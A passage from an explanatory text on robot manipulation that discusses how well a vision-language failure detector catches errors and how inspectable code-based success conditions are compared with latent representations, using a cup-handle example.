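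A second model could check the result, but it has trouble with the same distinctions. *Guardian* (2025) reports on a vision-language model trained to detect failures in robot manipulation. It recognised 96% of the attempts in which the robot made no progress. The execution failures it missed were mostly ones where the robot handled the correct object but left it in the wrong state or place. It was also weaker at checking plans, catching only 63% of the steps that involved the wrong object. Such a checker is likely to miss a turned cup, and would not be expected to count it as a failure unless Ben mentions the handle.

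The designer's choice is easier to inspect in some forms than in others. Huang and colleagues' system writes its conditions as code that refers to numbered points on an image, so Ben could check them before the robot moves and see that none involves the handle. He couldn't do this with a latent distance, or with the encoding that Strohm and colleagues' head produces from a sentence. But checking the conditions helps only if Ben knows what to look for, and someone has to check again whenever the model writes new ones.
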